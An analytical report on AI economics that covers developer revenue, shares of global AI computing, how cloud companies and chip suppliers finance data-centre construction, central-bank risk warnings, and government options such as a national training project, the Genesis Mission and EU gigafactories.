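These shares measure the amount of text, not revenue. Programming may well account for more than half of revenue, because programmers have a good reason to pay for the most capable models. But OpenRouter's largest users are coding tools and other AI agents, so its usage isn't typical of the whole market. OpenAI's consumer subscriptions, for example, cover a much wider mix of uses.

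Models lose customers at different rates depending on the task. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, while in translation it doesn't fall at all. In Merali's experiment, translators worked faster with larger models, but buyers of automated translation apparently see little reason to switch once a model is good enough. A developer that trained a very large model for translation might keep its customers for years, but those customers would have little reason to pay for its next model.

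If half of Anthropic's revenue came from programming, as on OpenRouter, it would be earning about $34 billion a year from it. If that were a fifth of the wages its customers saved, they would be saving $170 billion a year, or two-thirds of what all American software developers earn. It isn't plausible that customers are saving that much in wages alone, even though many of them are abroad. Some of the money must pay for programming that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic may also capture more than a fifth of the savings, or customers may be spending before they save anything, while they find out what the models can do.

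The revenue would be less secure if companies were spending this much without finding the models useful. That would be surprising, because existing customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Rijo, and the number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900. But few of these companies have been through a full budget cycle at the new level. The five largest customers also provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it could lose that revenue by enforcing them.

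### How much of the world's AI computing developers use

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Computing, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
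| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. By then manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, but some were not yet running. If chips take three months to install, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, their share was 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the share was probably less than half.

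The rest of the computing runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, scientific models and social media recommendation systems. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that Meta used about half of its AI computing to recommend posts and advertisements.

Training takes a much smaller part of the total. If all five developers divided their computing as OpenAI did in 2025, about 19% of the world's AI computing went on research and training. If a tenth of that was for final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs used about 2% of the world's AI computing. Both figures are extrapolations from one company, but even if the true shares were several times higher, final runs would be a small part of the total. The failure of one very large training run would therefore have little direct effect on data centre owners, though it could affect them indirectly if it made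 customers or investors doubt the value of better models.

SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of xAI's first Colossus site and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2025. SpaceX presumably expected to earn more from the rent than from using the chips for its own models.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also keep expanding for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing. They had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if total investment in AI, already close to $1 trillion, more than doubled every year.

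## How private investors are financing the spending

AI developers can keep expanding only if someone builds data centres years before anyone knows what the centres will earn. Until late 2025, the large cloud companies paid for most construction from the profits of their older businesses. In 2026 their spending rose to match the cash those businesses bring in, and they now raise a growing part of the money from bondholders, private lenders and new shareholders.

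### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the whole year. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect considerably more in 2027.

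The market research firm TrendForce forecasts capital spending for nine companies, including Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Its October forecast, which EconoTimes reports in *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), puts their combined spending at $957 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and above $1.5 trillion in 2027. Forecasts for 2026 have risen quickly. In *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), TrendForce forecast more than $520 billion for eight of the nine companies. By May 2026 it expected $830 billion for all nine.

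Published spending totals cover different companies, and most include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter. A June forecast from the research firm Dell'Oro, reported in ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), covers only data centres, but includes those of smaller cloud companies and telecoms operators.

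| Forecast for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $479 billion | AI servers sold to all buyers, without buildings or power (TrendForce) |
| $720–740 billion | All capital expenditure by four American companies (their own forecasts) |
| $957 billion | All capital expenditure by nine American and Chinese companies (TrendForce) |
| Over $1 trillion | Data centres worldwide, for AI and everything else (Dell'Oro) |

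Part of the growth comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments to rise by only 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. Some of the increase is because newer servers are more powerful, but memory and other parts are also scarce and expensive. In May, TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending to higher component prices.

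### Cash from existing businesses

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in after paying staff, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. Fitzgerald calculates that the four American companies had $62 billion of free cash flow in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

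Most forecasters expect it to fall further:

- Bank of America expects the large cloud companies' combined free cash flow to go from $204 billion in 2025 to about zero in 2026 and minus $131 billion in 2027, according to JRJ's *美银预测超大规模云厂商2027年自由现金流约负1310亿美元* (2026).
- Bank analysts in August expected minus $64 billion in 2026, minus $144 billion in 2027 and minus $186 billion in 2028 for the four companies, according to CFi's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026).
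- The credit rating agency S&P expects negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at each of six companies (the same four, Oracle and SpaceX), and no recovery until 2029, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*.

Cash flow will still be the largest source of money. Morgan Stanley estimates that the large cloud companies will bring in about $1 trillion in 2027 and spend more than $1.2 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn. Cash from their existing businesses could therefore pay for about four-fifths of the spending, if they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. Alphabet has already cut its buybacks from more than $60 billion a year to nothing.

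If a company pays for data centres in cash and they earn too little, its shareholders take the loss. The company would probably survive, since it could stop building and rely on income from its older businesses.

Microsoft is in a stronger position than the others. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that its cash flow beat expectations in October, while some rivals have had to rely more on capital markets. But free cash flow depends partly on accounting choices. Microsoft now assumes its data centres last 25 years instead of 15, which moved many of its leases into a category it doesn't count as capital expenditure. Morgan Stanley points out that this makes Microsoft's free cash flow look higher even though the company owes the same rent.

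### Corporate bonds

A company that sells bonds must pay interest on them whether or not its data centres make money. The large cloud companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to a Bank of England estimate in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve counts all debt connected with advanced computing, including private loans and project finance. By October 2026 borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of it, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai.

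Estimates of AI's share of the investment-grade bond market, which consists of bonds that rating agencies consider fairly safe, range from 8% to 31%. The Bank of England estimates that large cloud companies account for 8% of these bonds worldwide. Morgan Stanley leaves out bonds from banks and other financial companies, which raises the cloud companies' share to 19%. By the same measure, their share was 2% in 2025. The Federal Reserve also leaves out financial companies but counts every borrower connected with advanced computing, and gets 31%.

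Bondholders lose money only if the borrower can't pay, and they have a claim on its income from outside AI. A lender to Alphabet can count on advertising revenue even if every AI product fails. Oracle has less of this income, and investors charge it higher interest. Its ten-year bonds yield 6.9% and its thirty-year bonds 7.9%. Oracle has also taken $4.6 billion from customers in advance to help pay for its data centres. These payments work much like loans, because Oracle has to record interest on them.

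### Data centres that belong to someone else

A cloud company can also avoid borrowing for a data centre by renting it from a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows to build it. The vehicle usually has no other business, so its lenders rely on the cloud company's promise to pay rent. Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which lend directly, using money from insurers, pension funds and other investors.

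Bank of America estimates that this kind of project finance has raised about $215 billion for data centres since August 2025, around 30% of all the financing the bank counts. Bonds issued by a financing vehicle backed by a large cloud company pay 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points more interest than the cloud company's own bonds.

Meta is using a similar arrangement in Louisiana and Texas. It owns 20% of the two projects, which should cost $41 billion together, and will start renting the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. Suppose the Louisiana site costs $25 billion. Meta puts in $5 billion and the vehicle borrows the other $20 billion. (In practice, some of that might come from outside shareholders.)

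For the first few years, the vehicle spends the lenders' money on construction, and Meta pays no rent. Meta keeps the vehicle's debt off its balance sheet because it has concluded that it does not control the vehicle's most important activities. At the rates above, the vehicle pays $80–260 million a year more in interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds.

In 2029 Meta moves in and starts paying rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay the loans. If Meta's AI products earn less than it hoped, it still owes rent for the full lease. The lenders are more exposed once the lease ends, because the vehicle may still have debt and would need a new tenant.

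Such contracts therefore often include a residual value guarantee, in which the cloud company promises that the site will be worth at least a certain amount. Suppose Meta had guaranteed $12 billion and moved out when the vehicle still owed $15 billion. If the site then sold for $8 billion, Meta would pay $4 billion and the lenders would lose $3 billion.

The chain of payments is longer when the tenant rents the computers to someone else. OpenAI gets computing capacity from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. It had no debt of its own in March 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), but it had promised to buy about $665 billion of computing and other services. If OpenAI couldn't pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe rent to its landlords, whose lenders would depend on Oracle's ability to pay.

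Morgan Stanley counts $1.1 trillion of leases that the cloud companies and Nvidia have signed but not yet begun, including $329 billion at Microsoft, $279 billion at Meta and $261 billion at Oracle. It also counts $1.7 trillion of promised purchases, mostly from suppliers. Guarantees bring the total to more than $3.1 trillion. The Federal Reserve's estimate for seven companies is similar, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these obligations have grown faster than the companies' debt. Adding roughly $800 billion of debt brings the total close to the Bank of England's estimate of slightly more than $4 trillion.

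Both totals show how much of the cost a company could still owe after it no longer wanted the computers. They are not forecasts of losses, because the companies will pay over many years and get computing in return. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone had reached $924 billion by the end of September, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

### Finance from chip suppliers

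Some AI developers are too new or too risky to borrow cheaply, so chip companies have started to help them. Broadcom and Nvidia have both announced vehicles that sell bonds, buy chips with the proceeds and lease the chips to developers that have no credit rating. The chip company promises to cover the shortfall, up to an agreed limit, if a developer stops paying and the chips sell for less than it still owes. For example, if the developer owed $7 billion and the chips sold for $3 billion, the shortfall would be $4 billion.

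Broadcom's vehicle could finance chips for up to 20 gigawatts of computing. Goldman Sachs's estimates put the cost of the chips, servers and networks for the full 20 gigawatts at nearly $600 billion, far more than the vehicle has lent so far. But developers already use this kind of lease on a large scale. Parekh notes that Anthropic's computing contracts include about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's chips through Broadcom.

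The chip company would probably have to pay out on its guarantees when its own business is weak, because developers are most likely to default when demand for AI has disappointed. Second-hand chips are also cheap then, and few customers are buying new ones, so Nvidia or Broadcom could lose sales and owe money to bondholders in the same year.

### New shares

Shareholders have no right to repayment. They can lose everything if the company does badly, and they accept that risk because their gains have no fixed limit. For a developer with uncertain revenue, selling shares is therefore safer than borrowing.

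Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it before reporting its first operating profit. Its stock-market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, bringing the total to $192 billion, nearly two-thirds of what all the large cloud companies will raise from bonds this year. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and OpenAI will probably follow in 2027.

Established companies are selling shares too. Alphabet issued $50 billion of shares in the second quarter of 2026, after reducing its share count by 13% over the previous ten years. Existing shareholders gain only if the new data centres earn enough to make up for their smaller stakes in the company.

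### When suppliers pay their own customers

Several of these funding sources overlap, because cloud companies and chip suppliers invest in the developers that buy from them. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, and the developer spends the money on renting that company's computers, the cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue even though nobody outside the two firms has bought anything.

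Using data from the International Monetary Fund, Bank of America estimates that large cloud companies have invested about $300 billion in AI companies, which have promised to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing from the same investors. Lenders have supplied about $650 billion more. Even if the AI companies spent all of the $300 billion on computing, it would cover only about a fifth of the promised purchases. The rest has to come from their customers or other investors.

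Circular financing makes demand harder to measure, as the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) points out. It does not make the demand fake. Most of Anthropic's customers, for example, presumably have no financial tie to its suppliers, and suppliers in other industries also lend to their customers. Circular financing also means that one piece of bad news can hurt the same company in several ways. If a developer failed, the cloud company that had invested in it would lose its investment and its largest customer, and would still owe rent on the data centres it had leased for that customer.

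### What central banks fear and how the companies reply

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's main concern is that trouble in one market could now spread more easily to others, whereas a year earlier it was worried mainly about the amount of debt. The 2025 report cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors. On TrendForce's figures, the nine companies' total capital expenditure will reach half of that $5 trillion in two years.

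The US Federal Reserve warned that companies could lose more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest, iFeng reports. Market participants it surveyed in September and October mentioned AI more often than any other risk to the financial system. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and others involved in the AI boom, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The European Central Bank thinks that euro-area banks have little direct exposure, but that losses could reach them through the funds and insurers they deal with.

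The companies say demand for computing exceeds what they can supply. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors, "We can fund this plan," and expects the company's cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Bank analysts note that customers of the four American companies have signed contracts worth about $2.3 trillion. They expect the companies' free cash flow to rise well above its previous highs once the data centres are running.

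The growth in revenue is good evidence of current demand. The contracts are weaker evidence, because the $1.4 trillion that AI companies have promised to pay could make up as much as about 60% of the contracts' value. The reply also fits Meta less well, because Meta mostly needs computing for its own products. Meta has told investors that its Muse AI is expensive to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says Muse will become profitable once its sources of revenue are large enough.

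S&P's credit forecasts also depend on fairly favorable assumptions, generally that revenue growth speeds up and spending growth slows in 2028. S&P is watching for weak demand and overcapacity, and says the growing use of financing vehicles and guarantees makes the companies' credit harder to judge.

### What investors charge for the risk

Investors have not demanded much higher interest from the safest borrowers, as they would if they expected widespread losses. The Federal Reserve found that the extra interest on investment-grade corporate bonds over government bonds had changed little since its previous report and was still below its long-run median, though it had risen slightly for riskier companies. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank of England also saw a rise among lower-rated borrowers linked to AI.

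The premium on data-centre vehicles is also small, at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra interest. If lenders expect to lose half their money in a default, that compensates them for an extra default risk of roughly 0.8–2.6% a year. The risk they perceive is probably lower, since part of the premium covers the drawback of holding bonds that are hard to sell.

But these prices are weak evidence of whether AI data centres will pay for themselves. Someone who lends to Microsoft, or to a vehicle with Microsoft as its tenant, gets paid as long as Microsoft stays solvent, and Microsoft could lose a great deal of money on AI without risking insolvency. Oracle's bond prices are better evidence because Oracle depends more heavily on the boom, though the general rise in interest rates also affects them.

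Share prices depend more directly on future profits and have been volatile. In one week of November, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and then regained part of it. Nvidia led the swings, but its chief executive had just resigned over a personal scandal, so investors were not reacting only to news about AI demand. Before Anthropic's listing, some investors lowered the valuation they were discussing from $2 trillion to between $1.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion. The shares still opened 34% above the offer price.

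Private credit shows more strain. The Federal Reserve reports that investors are withdrawing more money from a group of funds that lend to businesses than they are putting in, and that the funds are limiting withdrawals. These funds lend to many industries, so AI may not be the cause, but data-centre developers could find it harder to borrow if the withdrawals continue.

Investors have so far been willing to fund the build-out, most of them on easy terms. That doesn't show they will get their money back. Britain's railway investors were just as willing in the 1840s, and many of them lost money. Bank of America says its bubble-risk indicator has not yet crossed the warning threshold of 0.8, but such an indicator can at best describe how investors are behaving.

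### How much more private investors could supply

Estimating the most that each source could provide gives a rough upper limit on private finance. The Bank of England's figures imply that companies worldwide issue about $3.8 trillion of investment-grade bonds a year. The table assumes that large cloud companies could increase their share of this issuance from 8% to 20%, that project finance could double, and that investors would keep buying new shares at the rate they bought Anthropic's and Alphabet's in 2026.

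| Source | Recent or forecast yearly amount | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' operating cash flow | $1.0 trillion (2027) | $1.0 trillion |
| Their bonds | $0.3 trillion | $0.76 trillion |
| Project finance | $0.17 trillion | $0.34 trillion |
| New shares | $0.24 trillion | $0.24 trillion |
| Total | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

The 20% share is a guess, and each further 10% of the bond market would add $380 billion. The total also counts some money twice, because developers spend much of what they raise on renting computers, which adds to the cloud companies' cash flow. And many new bonds only replace old ones that have come due. But the table leaves out the chip suppliers' cash and the Chinese companies' profits, which would raise the total. A ceiling of $2–2.5 trillion a year seems reasonable for the next few years.

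If the nine companies' spending grew 60% in 2028, the rate TrendForce expects for 2027, it would reach about $2.4 trillion, roughly the ceiling. Goldman Sachs forecasts that six American companies will spend an average of about $1.4 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, which is below the ceiling. Growth in AI revenue would also raise the ceiling by giving the cloud companies more cash of their own, while disappointing revenue would lower it by shrinking their cash flow and making lenders more cautious.

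The world's total saving is a much looser limit. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year and countries save roughly a quarter of it, so $2.3 trillion would be about 9% of all saving. But much of that saving goes to replacing worn-out buildings and machines, and governments and house buyers compete for the rest. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may already be pushing up interest rates around the world. Borrowing could therefore become so expensive that fewer data centres look worth building, even if lenders never refuse outright.

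A $100 billion training cluster is well within these limits. It would take about 4% of the ceiling, and Amazon alone is spending more than $200 billion in 2026. Cotra's method caps a single training run at $320 billion, and a cluster large enough for that run would cost $3–4.6 trillion. Building it would take everything private investors could supply for between one and two years, leaving nothing for the data centres that serve paying customers.

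## What governments could pay for

The largest governments can raise more money than any company. A government could pay for a training project outright and own the result, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. It could share the cost of data centres, power plants and grids with private investors. Or it could leave the spending to companies and take on some of their risk, by guaranteeing their loans, cutting their taxes or promising to buy computing power from them. No government has announced an outright training project close to the scale of the Manhattan Project. Public money has gone mainly into infrastructure and research, and most of the political argument has been about governments taking on companies' risk.

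### A national project with Apollo's budget

The most detailed estimate of an outright project is from 2025. Berg and Ho imagine that the American government starts the project, brings private computing under one organisation and spends $244 billion a year for three years, which is NASA's peak share of GDP during Apollo. They calculate the size of a 100-day training run like this:

*total FLOP = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2*

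The 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing than the year before. The next numbers are the H100's speed per dollar, the length of the run and 40% utilisation, and the final 2 accounts for 8-bit arithmetic. The project would spend about $586 billion on hardware, equivalent to roughly 17 million H100s. The run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 240 times as much as Grok 4.

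Most changes to the assumptions change the result by less than a factor of two. If performance per dollar improved 49% a year instead of 30%, the run would reach 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the project's own demand pushed chip prices up by 40%, the run would reach 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the chips last four years, the run would use up about $40 billion of hardware, a small part of what the government had bought.

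Berg and Ho check this figure by estimating how many chips the project could gather if it took over most of the country's AI computing. They extrapolate Nvidia's sales to American buyers and get 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and arithmetic of the first calculation, though, 27 million chips would give 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

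In this version the government needs control more than money, since companies would have bought most of the chips anyway. Berg and Ho think that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. Customers would lose the use of those chips.

### How much power it would need

Berg and Ho put the power for 27 million H100 equivalents at 7.4 gigawatts, which is probably much too low. They start from an eight-chip H100 server that draws 10,200 watts and add 10% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 38 gigawatts. They also assume that new chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would roughly halve the total for purchases spread over several years. They appear to have reached 7.4 gigawatts by also multiplying by the 40% utilisation.

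Utilisation doesn't measure electricity use, because a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power, and a site needs enough capacity for its peaks. Without the adjustment for utilisation, the requirement is about 18.5 gigawatts, or 2.5 times as much. The real figure would be somewhat lower, since servers seldom draw their rated maximum.

The correction matters because Berg and Ho argue that 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply the whole project at a single site. Even the 17 million chips in the budget calculation would need about 12 gigawatts. Building the plants in time would be harder than paying for them. At Berg and Ho's figure of about $1 billion per gigawatt, 18.5 gigawatts would cost $20 billion, less than 3% of the project's budget, but earlier work at Epoch AI found that plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build. Berg and Ho expect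 a government with emergency powers to be faster. The project could also divide the run between several sites.

The estimate assumes political support and leaves out how the project's demand would affect chip prices. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, might persuade Congress to pay for such a project, but it might also cut off the project's hardware supply. Developers also need time for intermediate training runs before they can scale up a thousandfold, and more money shortens that time only a little.

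The end of 2027 is no longer a realistic date, because the three years of spending were supposed to begin in 2025. Private AI investment in America, at about $640 billion in 2026, is now more than two and a half times the $244 billion a year imagined for the project. In July, *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) described plans for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion with its chips, or about two-thirds as much as the whole national project.

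### What Washington has done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the commission also wanted the Pentagon to help give the project priority. Critics objected that it had little evidence that China was racing to acquire artificial general intelligence.

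Two years later, Congress has not created the programme. The commission's next report backed a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, not to train the world's most capable general model. The Institute for Progress's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26. Genesis also has far less money. Congress had given the Energy Department $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for its nuclear security agency. The department had awarded $320 million and invited bids for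 another $294 million, mostly out of its regular budget.

For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office covering AI and quantum computing, which would also pay for AI supercomputers. By mid-2026, the House had signalled that it would not provide the extra money. The same request would cut the department's Office of Science by 13% to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop. Because of this cut of about $1.1 billion, the new office would add little to total research funding.

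Official announcements give larger numbers. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not break the total down by agency or year, or separate new money from old. The total presumably includes the Pentagon's contribution, which Skinner puts at more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. On the same day, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from partners, but this includes computing credits, access to models and expertise as well as cash.

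Federal loans are larger than federal research spending. In June 2026 the administration offered $17.5 billion in loans for ten nuclear reactors to meet demand from data centres (Associated Press, *Trump Gives $17.5 Billion in Loans for 10 Nuclear Reactors*, 2026). The reactors would not run until the mid-2030s, when any chips bought today will be obsolete. Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, reports a further $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects. Counting the full amounts as spending on AI would be misleading, because borrowers should repay the loans and other electricity customers will benefit too.

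### Europe, China and the Gulf

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI. The planned total is €30 billion, of which €20 billion should come from private investors. The rest is public money, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed.

Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) lists four smaller projects, which can each receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and three larger ones, which can each receive twice as much. The EU's total is up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and member states have to match both amounts. Most of the money depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's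 *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

An older and larger European figure is the €200 billion that the EU hopes to "mobilise" through its InvestAI initiative. Euronews (2025) reported that private investors would supply about 70% of the part meant for gigafactories.

| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US law funding AI for science and nuclear security | $265 million | Appropriated |
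| US Energy Department awards and call for projects | $614 million | Awarded or offered, mostly from existing budgets |
| US Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing | $1.2 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Genesis Mission, all agencies | Over $5 billion | Announced, with no breakdown |
| US loans for reactors and the Texas grid | $20.8 billion | Repayable |
| EU gigafactories, EU money for the first phase | About €1 billion | Committed |
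| EU gigafactories, all public money | Up to €10 billion | Mostly dependent on future budgets |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | A target that includes private money |

The American rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

China's spending is harder to total because much of it passes through state investment funds, local governments and state-owned banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, finds that state policy and capital support the spread of China's open-weight models. China set up a national fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry in 2024 and one of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for AI in 2025. Both invest over many years, so neither figure is comparable with an annual budget.

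The Gulf states invest mainly through sovereign wealth funds, which manage several trillion dollars and do not need a legislature to approve each year's spending. They could probably pay for a $100 billion cluster sooner than any European government. But the funds mostly buy shares in foreign developers or build data centres to rent out, and they expect a profit, so they behave much like the private investors in the previous section. Japan is paying for American infrastructure under a trade deal. According to Gardizy and colleagues, it is funding the power supply for the Ohio site, while the American government controls who gets the electricity.

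These programmes are small next to the imagined national project. The $5 billion for Genesis is 2% of one year of Berg and Ho's budget, and a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. Yet the United States could afford the larger sum if Congress wanted to. $244 billion a year is a little over a quarter of American defence spending (roughly $900 billion) and about a seventh of the fiscal 2025 federal deficit ($1.8 trillion). Spending that much would add about 0.8% of GDP to the deficit each year, which is a lot for a government already borrowing heavily in peacetime, but less than it has borrowed in emergencies.

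### Guarantees and tax relief

A loan guarantee costs the government nothing at first. Suppose a developer wants to build a $100 billion data centre, and lenders will provide $70 billion at 8% interest. If the government promises to repay them should the developer fail, they might lend $90 billion at 5%. The developer then needs only $10 billion of its own money instead of $30 billion, and its yearly interest falls from $5.6 billion to $4.5 billion. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described both effects in November 2025.

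If the developer defaults before repaying anything and the site sells for $30 billion, the government owes the lenders $60 billion. The guarantee's expected cost is $6 billion if the chance of this is 10%, and $18 billion if it is 30%. American budget rules require agencies to record the expected loss when they make the promise, so a guarantee looks cheap if officials are optimistic about repayment. As with the chip suppliers' guarantees, the losses would tend to come at a bad time, when tax revenue from technology companies had fallen.

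Friar had agreed with an interviewer that she meant a federal backstop, but soon withdrew the word. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

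OpenAI had already asked for other help that October, when Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, wrote to the White House. He proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment. He also proposed grants, loans and guarantees for industrial companies such as transformer makers and copper suppliers. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not for the industry as a whole. She also quoted an earlier letter in which OpenAI had asked for loans and tax credits for companies that build AI infrastructure.

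The tax credit has received less attention than the guarantee and could cost far more. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives its rate as 35%. If all $640 billion of American AI investment in 2026 had qualified, the credit would have cost $224 billion, almost as much as a year of the national project, and if half had qualified, $112 billion. Much of that money would have rewarded companies for building what they were going to build anyway, and the government would have owned none of what they built.

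A private company has since provided the kind of guarantee Friar described. In August 2026, Nvidia promised $105 billion to back OpenAI's campus in Ohio, and in return OpenAI will use only Nvidia equipment there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) adds that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are under way.

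Governments can also help without paying. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that looser rules can amount to a covert bailout. Its examples include a bill on energy permits that the Senate passed in November 2026 and a decision by the securities regulator to exempt some data-centre debt from its rules. "Bailout" seems too strong a word for the permitting bill, which would make construction easier but not repay anyone who lost money. The exemption is a better example because it helps lenders pass risky debt on to other investors. If enough pension funds and insurers ended up holding that debt, a government might feel obliged to rescue them.

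Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, argues that loans secured on fast-ageing chips will leave the American government bearing the risk, as Fannie Mae did. Investors assumed the government would save Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, and in 2008 it did. Feeley's prediction is speculation, but an expected rescue could encourage risky lending even if no official ever promises one.

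### Whether public money would add anything

A government has the strongest reason to pay when it wants something the market will not supply. National security is the usual example. A military may need a model that runs on classified data, or one that keeps working if a supplier withdraws. These needs justify buying secure computing and specialised models, but they are a weaker argument for a separate $732 billion project, because the government can buy access to what private developers have already built.

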